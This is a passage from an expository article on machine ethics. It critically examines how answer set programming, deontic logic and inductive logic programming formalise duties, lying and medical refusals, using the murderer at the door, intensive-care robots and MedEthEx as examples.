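ideal_world :- not trust(X).
:- not ideal_world.
```

Anyone with a maxim of lying is untrustworthy, and everyone else is trustworthy. Ganascia explains that the rules should ensure that one can trust at least one person in an ideal society. As printed in the conference paper, however, the third line makes the world ideal if there is somebody one *cannot* trust, and the constraint then requires such a world. If everyone told the truth, `ideal_world` would have no support and the answer set would disappear, while universal lying would pass, so the printed program would require "I" to lie.

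The same line appears twice in the paper, but Ganascia reports the verdict that his explanation supports, so the mistake is probably in the printed text and not in the program he ran. Changing the line to `ideal_world :- trust(X)` gives the intended result. An answer set then fails if "I" lies, because everyone lies and nobody is trustworthy, and passes if "I" tells the truth. The passage Wright discusses, from the journal version, has no `ideal_world` rule. In that passage, answer sets with a maxim of lying also contain `untrust`, and readers are left to conclude for themselves that the loss of trust is intolerable.

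The corrected test excludes lying as a general maxim, but it does not itself require anyone to reveal where the friend is. Telling the truth becomes the only option because another constraint forces an answer. Ganascia similarly says that Kant's imperative does not require everybody always to tell the truth. He adds a rule under which Peter lies whenever the truth could lead to a murder. "I" then cannot trust Peter but can still trust the others, so the society passes.

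The verdict also depends on how the program represents the lie. `tell(X, lie)` includes a speaker but no listener, so the only maxim available is roughly "when asked a question, lie". A maxim of lying only to people who intend murder would damage trust much less, but the program cannot express it. Ganascia defends omitting the listener as part of Kant's view, which treats speech as a public act. A critic could object that this choice of vocabulary determines the verdict in advance.

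### Constant: people who do not deserve the truth

In Constant's theory, the general rule in favour of truth has a more specific exception. Ganascia gives `tell` and `question` a listener, Y, because he takes Constant to treat speech as communication between particular people. The program keeps the Aristotelian values and worst consequences but lets people act on principles:

```
act(X, Goal, Action) :- solve_goal(X, Goal, Action),
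                        principle(X, Goal, Action).
principle(X, question(X, Y), tell(X, Y, truth)) :-
                        not not_deserve(Y, tell(X, Y, truth)).
principle(X, question(X, Y), tell(X, Y, lie)) :-
                        not_deserve(Y, tell(X, Y, truth)).
not_deserve(Y, tell(X, Y, truth)) :-
                        worst_consequence(tell(X, Y, truth), C),
                        worse(C, tell(X, Y, lie)).
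```

The principle is to tell the truth unless the solver can derive that the listener does not deserve it, and in that case to lie. A listener does not deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it would be worse than a lie.

This program yields only the lie, and Ganascia points out that it does so even though nobody has stated that lying is better than denouncing a friend. He is right that the program contains no such line. But it does contain the comparison it needs, as the derivation shows:

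1. The worst consequence of the truth is murder.
2. No rule makes murder better than a lie, so by default murder is worse than a lie.
3. The officer therefore does not deserve the truth.
4. This blocks the principle of telling the truth and triggers the principle of lying.

The same defaults also make a lie worse than murder. Both comparisons matter in the Aristotelian program, so it produces a tie. Constant's program prefers lying to denouncing because its exception uses only the comparison that favours the lie. If a designer reversed the rule to "lie, unless a lie would be worse than the worst consequence of the truth", the same values would satisfy the condition and the agent would tell the truth.

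Designers would still need to state preferences to handle smaller harms. If they listed embarrassment as a bad thing in the same way as murder, it would by default be worse than a lie, and the agent would lie to spare someone embarrassment. To prevent this, they would have to add that embarrassment is better than lying. If they listed disclosing a diagnosis as a bad thing, the scheduling agent would lie to the patient's employer about her appointment. It would also lie to the clinic nurse, because a truthful answer would disclose the diagnosis to her too.

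The word "deserve" is misleading as well, because the listener's conduct makes no difference. Suppose a neighbour asks about your friend out of concern while the officer is within earshot. A truthful answer would lead to murder, so by the last rule the neighbour does not deserve the truth. This is hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of what someone deserves, although it is close to Constant's remark about a truth that harms others.

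### Two lies in a Sartre story

A later ASP model separates what a person deserves for an act from the act's consequences. In their March 2025 slides, *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia use Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Pablo's Falangist captors ask him where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is with his family but says that he is in Madrid. When pressed again, he says that Ramon is in the cemetery. He means this as a lie too, but Ramon is there, and is captured and killed.

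The model records whether each statement is honest, whether it is true, whether its motive is kind and whether its outcome is good. Icard and colleagues then evaluate the two lies under five sets of rules:

| Rules | Madrid | Cemetery |
|---|---|---|
| Deontologism: no exception to the duty not to lie | not permitted | not permitted |
| Local principialism: lying is allowed if the listener does not deserve the truth | permitted | permitted |
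| Counterfactual principialism: the lie must also have a better result than honesty | permitted | not permitted |
| Expected consequentialism: the immediate expected value of each lie | permitted | not permitted |
| Actual consequentialism: the total actual value of both lies | not permitted | not permitted |

"Principialism" is their name for a relaxed deontologism that allows exceptions. Under its local form, the Falangists do not deserve the truth because they are hostile. The counterfactual form adds the comparison of results that the 2007 program had put inside `not_deserve`. Separating the two conditions matters because the two forms give different answers about the cemetery.

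Icard and colleagues say that expected consequentialism forbids the cemetery lie because Ramon died. But Pablo expected that lie to save Ramon, so a calculation based on his expectations should permit it. Counterfactual principialism has a related problem. Given what actually happened, the Madrid lie did no better than honesty, because an honest answer would have sent the soldiers to the family's house, where they would not have found Ramon. If the lies are judged by Pablo's beliefs instead, both would have saved him. It is therefore hard for either standard alone to permit the Madrid lie and forbid the cemetery lie, unless the values include more than Ramon's survival.

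### Other formal versions of Kant

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) compares three views of how a machine could apply the categorical imperative. On the "mere consistency" view, the machine deduces actions directly from facts. On the view from commonsense practical reasoning, it uses non-monotonic logic so that maxims can have exceptions. On the "coherency" view, its deliberation resembles belief revision, the process of changing a body of beliefs to accommodate new ones. Ganascia thought Kant had defined his imperative within classical logic, and suggested extending it with non-monotonic logic. Any system of maxims would then be acceptable if one could prove it consistent with the rules about trust.

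In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) takes a different approach with a logic called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. In this logic, a maxim combines an action with its purpose, so a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life has a different maxim from someone who cuts to kill. Many approaches to machine ethics instead list forbidden actions, and a simple ban on harm would forbid surgery.

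Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant's test looks for. Olson adopts the practical interpretation, on which a maxim fails if its action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it. In one example, Karli wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to repay Jan. The test has three steps:

1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes somebody a false promise. The logic produces this law by replacing Karli with "every agent" and Jan with "some agent".
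2. She also wills to act on her own maxim in that world.
3. The logic checks for a contradiction, using background facts. Someone else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them.

In that world nobody believes the promise, so it does not bring in money. But when Karli acts on her maxim, she wills that it does. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible.

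Olson gives formal proofs for two other cases. If everyone murdered their rivals for a job, someone would murder Karli, so murder would not give her secure employment. If everyone refused to help others in order to have more leisure, Karli would not get the help she needs to stay alive, and she has to be alive to will anything. The proofs rely on facts about causes and other people's aims, not on a list of forbidden acts. However, the murder proof omits what most people would consider the main objection to murder, the harm to the victim.

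Trust again depends on how a background fact is worded. In Olson's example, one false promise anywhere stops people from believing promises. In Ganascia's corrected program, society passes as long as there is one trustworthy person. Neither describes a real society, where people keep making and believing promises despite a fair number of liars. Olson acknowledges this, citing Powers, and plans to add ways of expressing "few" and "most".

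The result for the murderer at the door, a case Olson did not test, would also depend on the background facts. Suppose the maxim is to lie to murderers to save their victims. If murderers expect such lies, the lie stops working when everyone tells it, and the maxim fails. If the murderer thinks that nobody knows what he intends, he may still believe the lie, and the maxim could pass.

### Does the program represent the theory?

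A solver can show what follows from a program, but not that the program expresses Aristotle's or Kant's ethics. For example, Olson proves that Karli may not refuse to help anyone for the sake of leisure. The logic then derives that she must help someone, but the formula keeps the original purpose, so its literal meaning is that she has a duty to help someone *in order to have leisure time*. This follows from how Olson defines obligation, and it is hard to imagine Kant accepting it.

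Wright objects that Ganascia wrongly expresses both Aristotle's and Kant's ethics in terms of consequences. Aristotle's ethics centers on the judgment of a person of good character, which does not appear in a program that ranks outcomes. She concludes that the answer sets only reflect the programmer's choices. Kant scholars object to using his ethics in this way at all. In Philosophy Talk's *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II*, a contributor reports that he consulted three of them about a puzzle based on Kant's theory, and all three implied he had butchered the theory. He had assumed it was a recipe for working out what is right or wrong.

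Wright also thinks that Ganascia modelled the wrong dispute. On her reading, Kant's essay is about a legal duty not to lie in official declarations, such as testimony in court. Her own ASP program has three rules: a witness must tell the truth, may lie to prevent harm, and must lie to prevent harm. Each rule can override the others. When she requires at least one ruling, the solver finds three answer sets. Telling the truth is obligatory in one, lying is obligatory in another, and lying is merely permitted in the third. Wright leaves the choice among them to a court. If the court decides that preventing harm never excuses perjury, only the ruling that telling the truth is obligatory remains.

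This has the advantage of showing the conflict before anyone resolves it. But Wright's program is also an interpretation. It includes the fact that the speaker is under oath. Someone answering the door to the Gestapo is not under oath, so the program does not answer Constant's question about the friend.

The best defence of such models is that they expose hidden assumptions. In the journal article, Ganascia aims to clarify ideas and assumptions, and to use solvers to compare ethical theories rigorously. The first aim is easier to defend. The verdict for Aristotle depends on a preference that someone has to add, the verdict for Kant on a verb without a listener, and the verdict for Constant on an exception that works in one direction. A prose summary could easily hide all three, whereas a reader who rejects the model's verdict can point to the line responsible. The comparison between theories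 is much weaker evidence, because a different programmer could reverse a verdict while claiming to follow the same philosopher.

Two other limits come from what these programs cannot express. A project description from SCAI, an AI centre at Sorbonne University, notes that earlier ASP work by Ganascia's team lacked causal models and operators for obligation and permission. In the case at the door, murder is listed as a consequence of telling the truth, although the murderer decides to kill. Constant's principle, as Ganascia words it, says that you *don't have to* tell the truth to someone who doesn't deserve it. Wright observes that this might also permit telling the truth, but no answer set of the program allows for it. Because Ganascia's program cannot represent permission, it treats the absence of a duty to tell the truth as a requirement to lie.

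## Obligation and permission: the intensive-care robots

Deontic logic has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, which Ganascia's programs lacked. It began as a special case of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken trace the academic field to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright.

One operator is enough to define the others. If OB p means "it ought to be that p", then:

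| Status of p | Definition | If p is "the patient gets the drug" |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | OB p | she ought to get it |
| Forbidden | OB ¬p | she ought not to get it |
| Permitted | ¬OB ¬p | it is false that she ought not to get it |
| Optional | ¬OB p and ¬OB ¬p | she may get it or go without |

Standard deontic logic adds three principles to classical logic, which Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, label K, D and NEC:

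- **K:** OB(p → q) → (OB p → OB q). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- **D:** OB p → ¬OB ¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **NEC:** if logic alone proves p, then OB p.

There is no axiom OB p → p, because people often fail to do what they ought to do. Logicians usually interpret OB p using possible worlds, so that OB p is true if p is true in every world that meets the norms.

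These principles have odd consequences. By NEC, it ought to be that the nurse comes or doesn't come. *Deontic Logic*, an online text, notes that it is hard to find a sense in which a logical truth is obligatory, though one could read OB p as "p follows from what the norms require". Ross's paradox is harder to accept. If a letter ought to be mailed, K and NEC imply that it ought to be mailed or burned. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) states that standard deontic logic fails most of the field's benchmark examples.

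The definition of permission is also ambiguous, since a code may expressly allow an act or may just not forbid it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, call these strong and weak permission. A robot that needed only weak permission could do anything its designers had forgotten to forbid. Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, describe a solver that adds deontic operators to ASP and distinguishes the two kinds of permission. Its `&permitted` operator requires a positive derivation, while `&permitted_implicitly` requires only that the solver cannot derive a prohibition.

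### Duties that belong to an agent

Standard deontic logic describes states of affairs without assigning them to anyone. "It ought to be that the patient in bed two gets pain relief" doesn't tell a nurse or a robot whose job that is. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, therefore use a logic of Horty's that has two operators for agents:

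- `does(α, P)`: agent α sees to it that P.
- `ought(α, P)`: agent α ought to see to it that P.

They stress that the second does not mean "it ought to be that α sees to it that P". Suppose a robot can give a patient the standard drug, which reliably dulls her pain, or an untested one, which will either end the pain completely or kill her. In the best outcome, the robot gives the new drug and it works. If "it ought to be" means "it is true in the best outcomes", then it ought to be that the robot sees to it that she gets the new drug. But the robot can't control how she reacts, and few people would conclude that it ought to take the risk.

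Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues explain Horty's operators in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*. Each option open to an agent is a set of possible outcomes, because what happens also depends on other agents. An agent sees to it that P if P is true in every outcome of the option it takes. One option beats another if each of its outcomes is at least as good as each of the other's, and at least one is better. The agent ought to see to it that P if P is true in every outcome of every unbeaten option. The untested drug could turn out better or worse than the standard one, so neither option beats the other. Under this definition, the robot has no duty to give the untested drug and no duty to give the standard one.

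### Acting only on proof

Bringsjord and colleagues propose that robots perform only actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". The method has four steps:

1. People choose an ethical code. They may mix theories, for example by using a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a deontological one for mercy killing.
2. They translate the code into formulas, and add general truths about time and action and particular facts such as the hospital's floor plan.
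3. For every meaningful action, a theorem prover looks for a proof from all these formulas that the action is at least permissible.
4. If the automated methods reach no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while people resolve the question with interactive proof software.

Their main reason is trust. A robot may pass every trial and still fail the next case, whereas a proof covers all the cases its premises describe. They also choose natural deduction, a style of proof that people can follow, in which one makes a supposition and derives its consequences.

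The example is set in an intensive-care unit at night. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but can suffer extreme pain that only a very costly medication controls. The two bad actions available are `term`, which means ending H1's life support without human authorisation to provide organs for five people on waiting lists, and `delay`, which means giving H2's medication late to save the hospital money.

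There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and O is closer to common sense and applies to R2. J* and O* each extend one of these to the other robot:

| Code | Duties if the code is in force |
|---|---|
| J | `ought(R1, term)` |
| O | `ought(R2, ¬delay)` |
| J* | the duty in J, and `ought(R2, delay)` |
| O* | the duty in O, and `ought(R1, ¬term)` |

In their English paraphrase of J*, Bringsjord and colleagues write that R1 ought to see to the delay of H2's medication. In the formula, that duty belongs to R2, the robot that looks after H2. This mistake matters because their method relies on overseers who understand the robots' reasoning through ordinary English, and an overseer who read only the paraphrase would have assigned the duty to the wrong robot.

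They rank the four possible outcomes with marks instead of numbers, to avoid suggesting that the ranking has to be utilitarian:

| | R2 gives the medication on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 continues life support** | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| **R1 ends life support** | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

The last ingredient is an assumption that the robots fulfil their obligations. For each code, the prover then tries to derive the best outcome. For O* the proof is short:

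1. Suppose that O* is in force.
2. O* includes O, so `ought(R2, ¬delay)`.
3. O* also gives `ought(R1, ¬term)`.
4. The robots do what they ought to do, so `does(R2, ¬delay)` and `does(R1, ¬term)`.
5. Together these give the best outcome.

The answer is "yes" for O* and "no" for the other three codes, where "no" means that there is no proof. Under O, the best outcome is still possible, but R1 has no duty to continue or end life support and might end it. Under J, R1 ends life support whatever R2 does. Under J*, the prover could derive the worst outcome.

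Under the printed assumption, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. This covers only "stringent" obligations, but the codes contain a single "ought", so step 4 also needs a premise that their duties are stringent. Bringsjord and colleagues call the proofs easy "assuming that obligations are stringent".

The four queries also leave out the central rule of the proposal, since none of them tests whether an action is permissible. That rule would change the result for O. Nothing in O proves that ending life support is permissible, or that continuing it is, so a robot that acted only on proof could do neither. R1 would have to suspend its behaviour and ask, which would keep H1 alive as long as the machine ran without R1's help.

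### People supply the ranking

The method selects O* because it is the only code that guarantees the best outcome, and people decided which outcome was best. Baniasadi and colleagues use the same ward with a utilitarian ranking, in which ending life support has a utility of 1 for R1 and delaying the medication has a utility of 2 for R2. They average the two robots' utilities:

| Outcome | Average utility |
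|---|---|
| Both actions | 1.5 |
| Delay only | 1 |
| End life support only | 0.5 |
| Neither action | 0 |

With this ranking, only J* would guarantee the top outcome, and the same procedure would select it. The proof shows that a code guarantees the outcome a ranking places highest, which is useful if people already have good reasons for the ranking.

Baniasadi and colleagues also have a deontological ranking, in which doing neither action is best, doing just one is worse, and doing both is worst. To combine the rankings, they give one priority and use the other to break ties. If the deontological ranking has priority, utility makes delaying the medication less bad than ending life support, which gives the same order as Bringsjord and colleagues had.

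This order is right, but the reason for it is bad. The tie breaks this way only because saving money on medication has twice the utility of providing organs for five people. Swapping the two utilities, which a utilitarian would probably find more plausible, would make killing H1 less bad than giving H2 her medication late.

Even with the agreed order, the definition of a better option gives R2 no duty to avoid delaying the medication. If R2 gives the medication on time, the outcome is either the best one or the one in which R1 ends life support. If R2 delays, H1 might still live, which is better than the outcome in which R2 is on time but R1 ends life support. Neither option is therefore better than the other. Baniasadi and colleagues conclude that giving the medication on time is the better option, but this does not follow from their definition. It would follow from comparing R2's options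 separately for each thing R1 might do, since in both cases the outcome is better if H2 gets her medication on time.

### Fulfilled duties and true descriptions

The assumption that robots fulfil their duties depends on more than good software. R2 may set out on time and find that the pharmacy is out of stock or that a trolley is blocking the corridor. `does(R2, ¬delay)` is then false, and the proof does not cover the night that follows. Bringsjord and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that people working with robots will sometimes fail to meet their obligations, and that their two basic conditions, to take only permissible actions and to perform the obligatory ones, do not cover what happens after such a failure.

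The proof also depends on a correct description of the ward. H1 is supposed to come off life support gradually, so R1 may have to reduce the support as part of her care. Somebody has to decide when a reduction counts as `term`, because the four codes contain no rule about this. Mistakes in the input are also easy to make, as the paraphrase of J* shows. In a program listing, Baniasadi and colleagues also swap the utilities that their worked example gives R1 for two of the outcomes, and a prover would accept either version.

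Contradictory facts are worse, because a classical prover can derive anything from them (the principle of explosion). If one monitoring program reports that H1 is breathing unaided and another reports that she isn't, the prover can prove that `term` is permissible. Requiring proof before acting then no longer excludes any action, so the robot needs to check its premises for consistency before it looks for permission. A later paper, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), considers an "adjudicator" agent that has to solve an ethical problem using inconsistent reports from other agents.

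### Stopping to ask people

Suspending action and consulting people is a sensible fallback when waiting is harmless. If R1 has no verdict about changing H1's life support, it can leave the machine as it is and call a doctor. But if R2 suspends action while H2 is in pain, it delays her medication, which O* forbids. Bringsjord and colleagues do not discuss the harm that waiting can cause, although their robots work at night, when hospitals have fewer people to ask.

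The robot also needs a rule for when to stop looking for a proof. Baniasadi and colleagues point out that deduction in first-order logic, which has variables and expressions for "all" and "some", is undecidable, meaning that no procedure always finishes with a correct yes or no. In practice, "no verdict" often means that time has run out. A designer could set a deadline for each type of action and an interim action for the robot to take if the deadline passes. R1 might maintain the current level of support, and R2 might give the last dose a doctor prescribed, if the record shows it is due. These interim actions are ethical rules too, so people would have to include them in the code and have the prover check them in advance.

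### Four million formulas

Bringsjord and colleagues name the tension between expressiveness and speed as one of three threats to their approach, since logics that can express more tend to take longer to compute with. They estimate that the code, the general truths and the facts about a hospital would total no more than four million formulas, and they say that provers could already handle sets of about that size fast enough in 2006.

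The paper doesn't explain where the figure of four million comes from, and the number of formulas is a poor guide to how long a proof takes. A few formulas with nested quantifiers can be harder to reason with than a long list of room numbers. The intensive-care example needs only about a dozen simple formulas. Asimov's first law would require a richer logic, because its formula covers every robot, every human and every state of affairs that would injure the human.

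Baniasadi and colleagues avoid undecidability by fixing a finite list of agents, worlds and formulas. A program can check a complete description of this finite kind in polynomial time. This works for two robots and two actions, but designers must decide in advance which possibilities the robots will consider.

### Chisholm's paradox

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that arises because someone has violated another obligation. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot handle these obligations. Bringsjord and colleagues present his paradox with a surgeon called Jones, where s means that Jones performs lifesaving surgery and t means that he tells the patient he is going to. The first four lines describe the case:

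1. OB s. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. OB(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → OB ¬t. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He doesn't perform it.

The logic then yields a contradiction:

5. OB s → OB t, from line 2 by K.
6. OB t, from lines 1 and 5.
7. OB ¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬OB ¬t, from line 6 by D.

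Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, although the situation is possible and has probably occurred. If a robot on Jones's ward reasoned in this logic, one surgeon's failure to operate would let it prove that any action was permissible.

Rewording the premises removes the contradiction but loses part of their meaning. Line 2 could become "if he performs the surgery, he ought to tell the patient", or s → OB t. But this is true only because Jones doesn't operate, and "if he performs the surgery, he ought to sing" is true for the same reason. Line 3 could become OB(¬s → ¬t), but that follows from line 1 alone, so it adds nothing. With this change, line 6 would still hold, and Jones ought to promise an operation he won't perform.

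Others have tried to separate the obligations in time. Gupta and colleagues repeat a version of the paradox in which this does not help, because all the duties apply at the same time. There ought to be no dogs, and if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs, and there are in fact dogs.

### Conditional obligation

Dyadic deontic logic has an operator with two places, OB(q | p), which means that q ought to be, given p. Suppose we rank the four things Jones might do from best to worst:

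1. He operates and tells the patient.
2. He operates without telling her.
3. He does neither.
4. He tells her but doesn't operate.

OB(q | p) is true if q holds in the best of the cases where p holds. Jones ought to operate, because he does so in the best case of all. Given that he operates, he ought to tell the patient. Given that he doesn't, he ought not to tell her, because the third case, where he does neither, is better than the fourth, where he only tells her. All three duties hold without contradiction.

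Jones still needs to know what he ought to do now, so he has to derive an unconditional duty from a conditional one. *Factual* detachment applies when the condition is a fact. Jones doesn't operate, so he ought not to tell her. *Deontic* detachment applies when the condition is itself a duty. He ought to operate, so he ought to tell her. Each inference seems reasonable separately, but accepting both brings back the contradiction. Bringsjord's laboratory later included elements of conditional logic in the top layer of the system described in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*.

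### Defeasible deontic logic

Another repair combines deontic operators with rules that have exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes the three kinds of rule in defeasible deontic logic. Strict rules have no exceptions, defeasible rules hold unless there is evidence to the contrary, and defeaters can only block a conclusion. The Jones case needs three defeasible rules that create obligations, marked ⇒O, and one fact:

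```
r1:            ⇒O  surgery
r2:  surgery   ⇒O  tell
r3:  ¬surgery  ⇒O  ¬tell
     ¬surgery
```

Rule r1 has no condition, and no other rule conflicts with it, so Jones ought to operate. Rule r2 doesn't apply because there is no surgery. Rule r3 does apply, so he ought not to tell the patient. In this logic, the violated duty to operate still holds alongside the new duty not to tell the patient.

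A designer who wanted deontic detachment could change the condition of r2 to "surgery is obligatory". Rules r2 and r3 would then both apply and conflict. The logic would draw no conclusion about telling the patient unless the designer gave one of the rules priority. This sceptical policy towards conflicting defaults prevents an explosion, but it leaves Jones without advice on that question.

Governatori and colleagues also allow one rule to list several duties in order, each of which applies if someone violates the one before. R2's rule could be to give the medication at eight or, failing that, to give it as soon as possible and tell the nurse.

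Computing the conclusions of defeasible deontic logic takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, much less than ASP's worst case. *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) nevertheless implements the logic as an ASP meta-program, a program that reasons about other rules, and measures its performance on benchmarks. Cabalar and Moar object that systems of this kind have their own input language, so a hospital that already schedules its operations in ASP could not simply add duties to its existing program.

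### Norms as constraints in ASP

Gupta and colleagues represent obligations directly as ASP constraints. On their approach, a norm limits which answer sets are acceptable and never produces a conclusion. With surgery in place of their example of going to help the neighbours, their program is:

```
-surgery :- not surgery, not -surgery.
:- surgery, not tell.
:- -surgery, not -tell.
-surgery.
```

The minus sign is the keyboard form of ¬, and the solver may assume either `tell` or `-tell`. The first line represents the duty to operate and has the same form as the rule "tell if you do not tell", which has no answer set. It therefore rules out any answer set in which Jones has neither operated nor failed to operate. The fact in the last line makes `not -surgery` false, so the first rule does not apply. The third line then requires `-tell`. The only answer set is {-surgery, -tell}, and there is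 no contradiction.

This solution works well if one only wants to know what Jones should do after failing to operate, but it removes his duty to operate. Gupta and colleagues intend the program to drop an obligation when someone violates it, as they think a person would. Many people would say that Jones still ought to operate if there is time, or at least that he owes the patient an explanation.

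The program is also a poor guide for planning. Without the last line, and with the solver free to assume either value for surgery, it has two acceptable answer sets. In one, Jones operates and tells the patient, and in the other he does neither. The program does not rank the first above the second, so an agent that used it to plan could escape a duty by planning to violate it. Hatschka and colleagues instead use weak constraints, which a solver may violate for a penalty. If not operating carries a penalty, the solver chooses the answer set in which Jones operates, and the other remains available if he fails to operate.

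### Keeping the violated duty

Cabalar and Moar's solver weakens axiom D. An act may be both obligatory and forbidden, but only once it is known whether someone has done it, because one of the two norms has then been violated. The solver also has a conditional obligation that takes account of violations. In its notation, the Jones case could be:

```
&obligatory{surgery}.
&obligatory{tell | surgery}.
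&obligatory{-tell | -surgery}.
-surgery.
```

The second line makes telling the patient obligatory if Jones operates, or if he ought to operate and nothing shows that he hasn't. Before anyone knows what he will do, he therefore ought to tell her. Once `-surgery` is recorded, this duty lapses and the third line forbids him to tell her. The duty to operate remains in the answer set, where the solver can report it as violated. The rules apply deontic detachment while Jones can still do his duty and factual detachment afterwards. This seems closer to how people reason about such cases than any of the other repairs.

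The weakened axiom can hide a conflict between duties in a badly written ethical code. If R2 has a duty to give a drug and a duty not to give it, the program has no answer set until R2 acts. After R2 acts, the program has one answer set, in which R2 has violated one duty. A hospital that ran the program only on past cases would therefore blame the robot and miss the conflict.

The solver can also produce English explanations of its conclusions. These are sentences that a programmer attaches to the rules, so they can differ from the rules in the way the paraphrase of J* differed from its formula.

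The intensive-care codes could have a contrary-to-duty rule of the same kind:

```
&forbidden{delay}.
&obligatory{alert_nurse} :- &violated_prohibition{delay}.
delay.
```

R2 now has to alert the nurse about the late medication, and the prohibition still applies. But `delay` describes only a state of affairs, as in standard deontic logic, so it is true whether R2 withheld the medication or the pharmacy ran out. The programmer could write `delay(r2)` to name the agent, but someone would still have to define when R2 counts as having caused the delay.

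## Learning from medical cases which duty prevails

Under each of the codes for the intensive-care robots, a robot could fulfil all its duties together, but nurses often have duties that conflict. If a patient refuses a drug that would help him, his nurse has reason both to respect his decision and to press him to change it. In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross called such reasons prima facie duties, meaning duties that a person should satisfy unless a stronger duty overrides them in the case at hand.

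Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, list Ross's seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and develop one's own talents. Each resembles a default rule, but the list sets no priorities among them except that avoiding harm is stronger than doing good. Suppose a nurse has promised a patient not to tell his daughter that he fell, and then realises that the daughter could prevent the next fall. Her duty to keep the promise now conflicts with her duty to do good by telling the daughter. Ross advised using intuition to resolve such conflicts, but Anderson and colleagues object that people could then justify whatever they wanted by declaring the duty that favours it the most important.

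A single duty would avoid such conflicts. An earlier program by the same team, JEREMY, estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would cause each person, multiplied the estimates by their likelihood and recommended the action with the highest total. The team abandoned this theory because it can favour killing one person to save five, much like ending H1's life support to provide organs. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a well-programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, meaning to bring about enough of it. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, kept several duties and tried to learn from cases which one prevails.

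### A refusal in three numbers

When a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, the program MedEthEx advises the health worker whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score for each of three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. The scores range from −2, a serious violation of the duty, to +2, the greatest satisfaction of it.

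Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of both outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

Three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two degrees of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The team trained MedEthEx on four of them. It took the right answers from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order:

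| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. a life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2. relief from a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. chemotherapy that would add some months, in the false belief that he has no cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
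| 4. safe surgery that would transform his life, because he is depressed | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's, so a positive number means that the duty favours the right action. Swapping the two actions reverses the signs and gives four negative examples.

### The learned rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Here it had to find a rule for when one action is preferable to another, which should hold for every positive example and for no negative one. With Δ for the first action's score minus the second's, and leaving out conditions that every case meets, MedEthEx learned that the first action is preferable if at least one of these clauses is true:

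1. Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δharm ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δbenefit ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

In plain English, the health worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose a large benefit.

Suppose a patient in severe pain refuses an antibiotic for a mild wound infection because she wants everyone to leave her alone. The drug would prevent some harm but not otherwise improve her life, and the pain makes her refusal less than fully autonomous. Trying again to change her mind scores (1, 0, −1) for preventing harm, improving her life and respecting her autonomy, while accepting her refusal scores (−1, 0, 1).

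- Trying again minus accepting is (2, 0, −2). Clauses 1 and 2 fail on autonomy, but clause 3 is true, so trying again is preferable.
- Accepting minus trying again is (−2, 0, 2). No clause is true, so the rule does not also prefer accepting.

If she instead refused out of a lifelong conviction, accepting her refusal would score 2 on autonomy. The second difference would then be (−2, 0, 3), and by clause 1 the health worker should accept. This patient's case is one of the 14 possible cases outside the four used for training, and the rule decides all 14 correctly by the team's standard.

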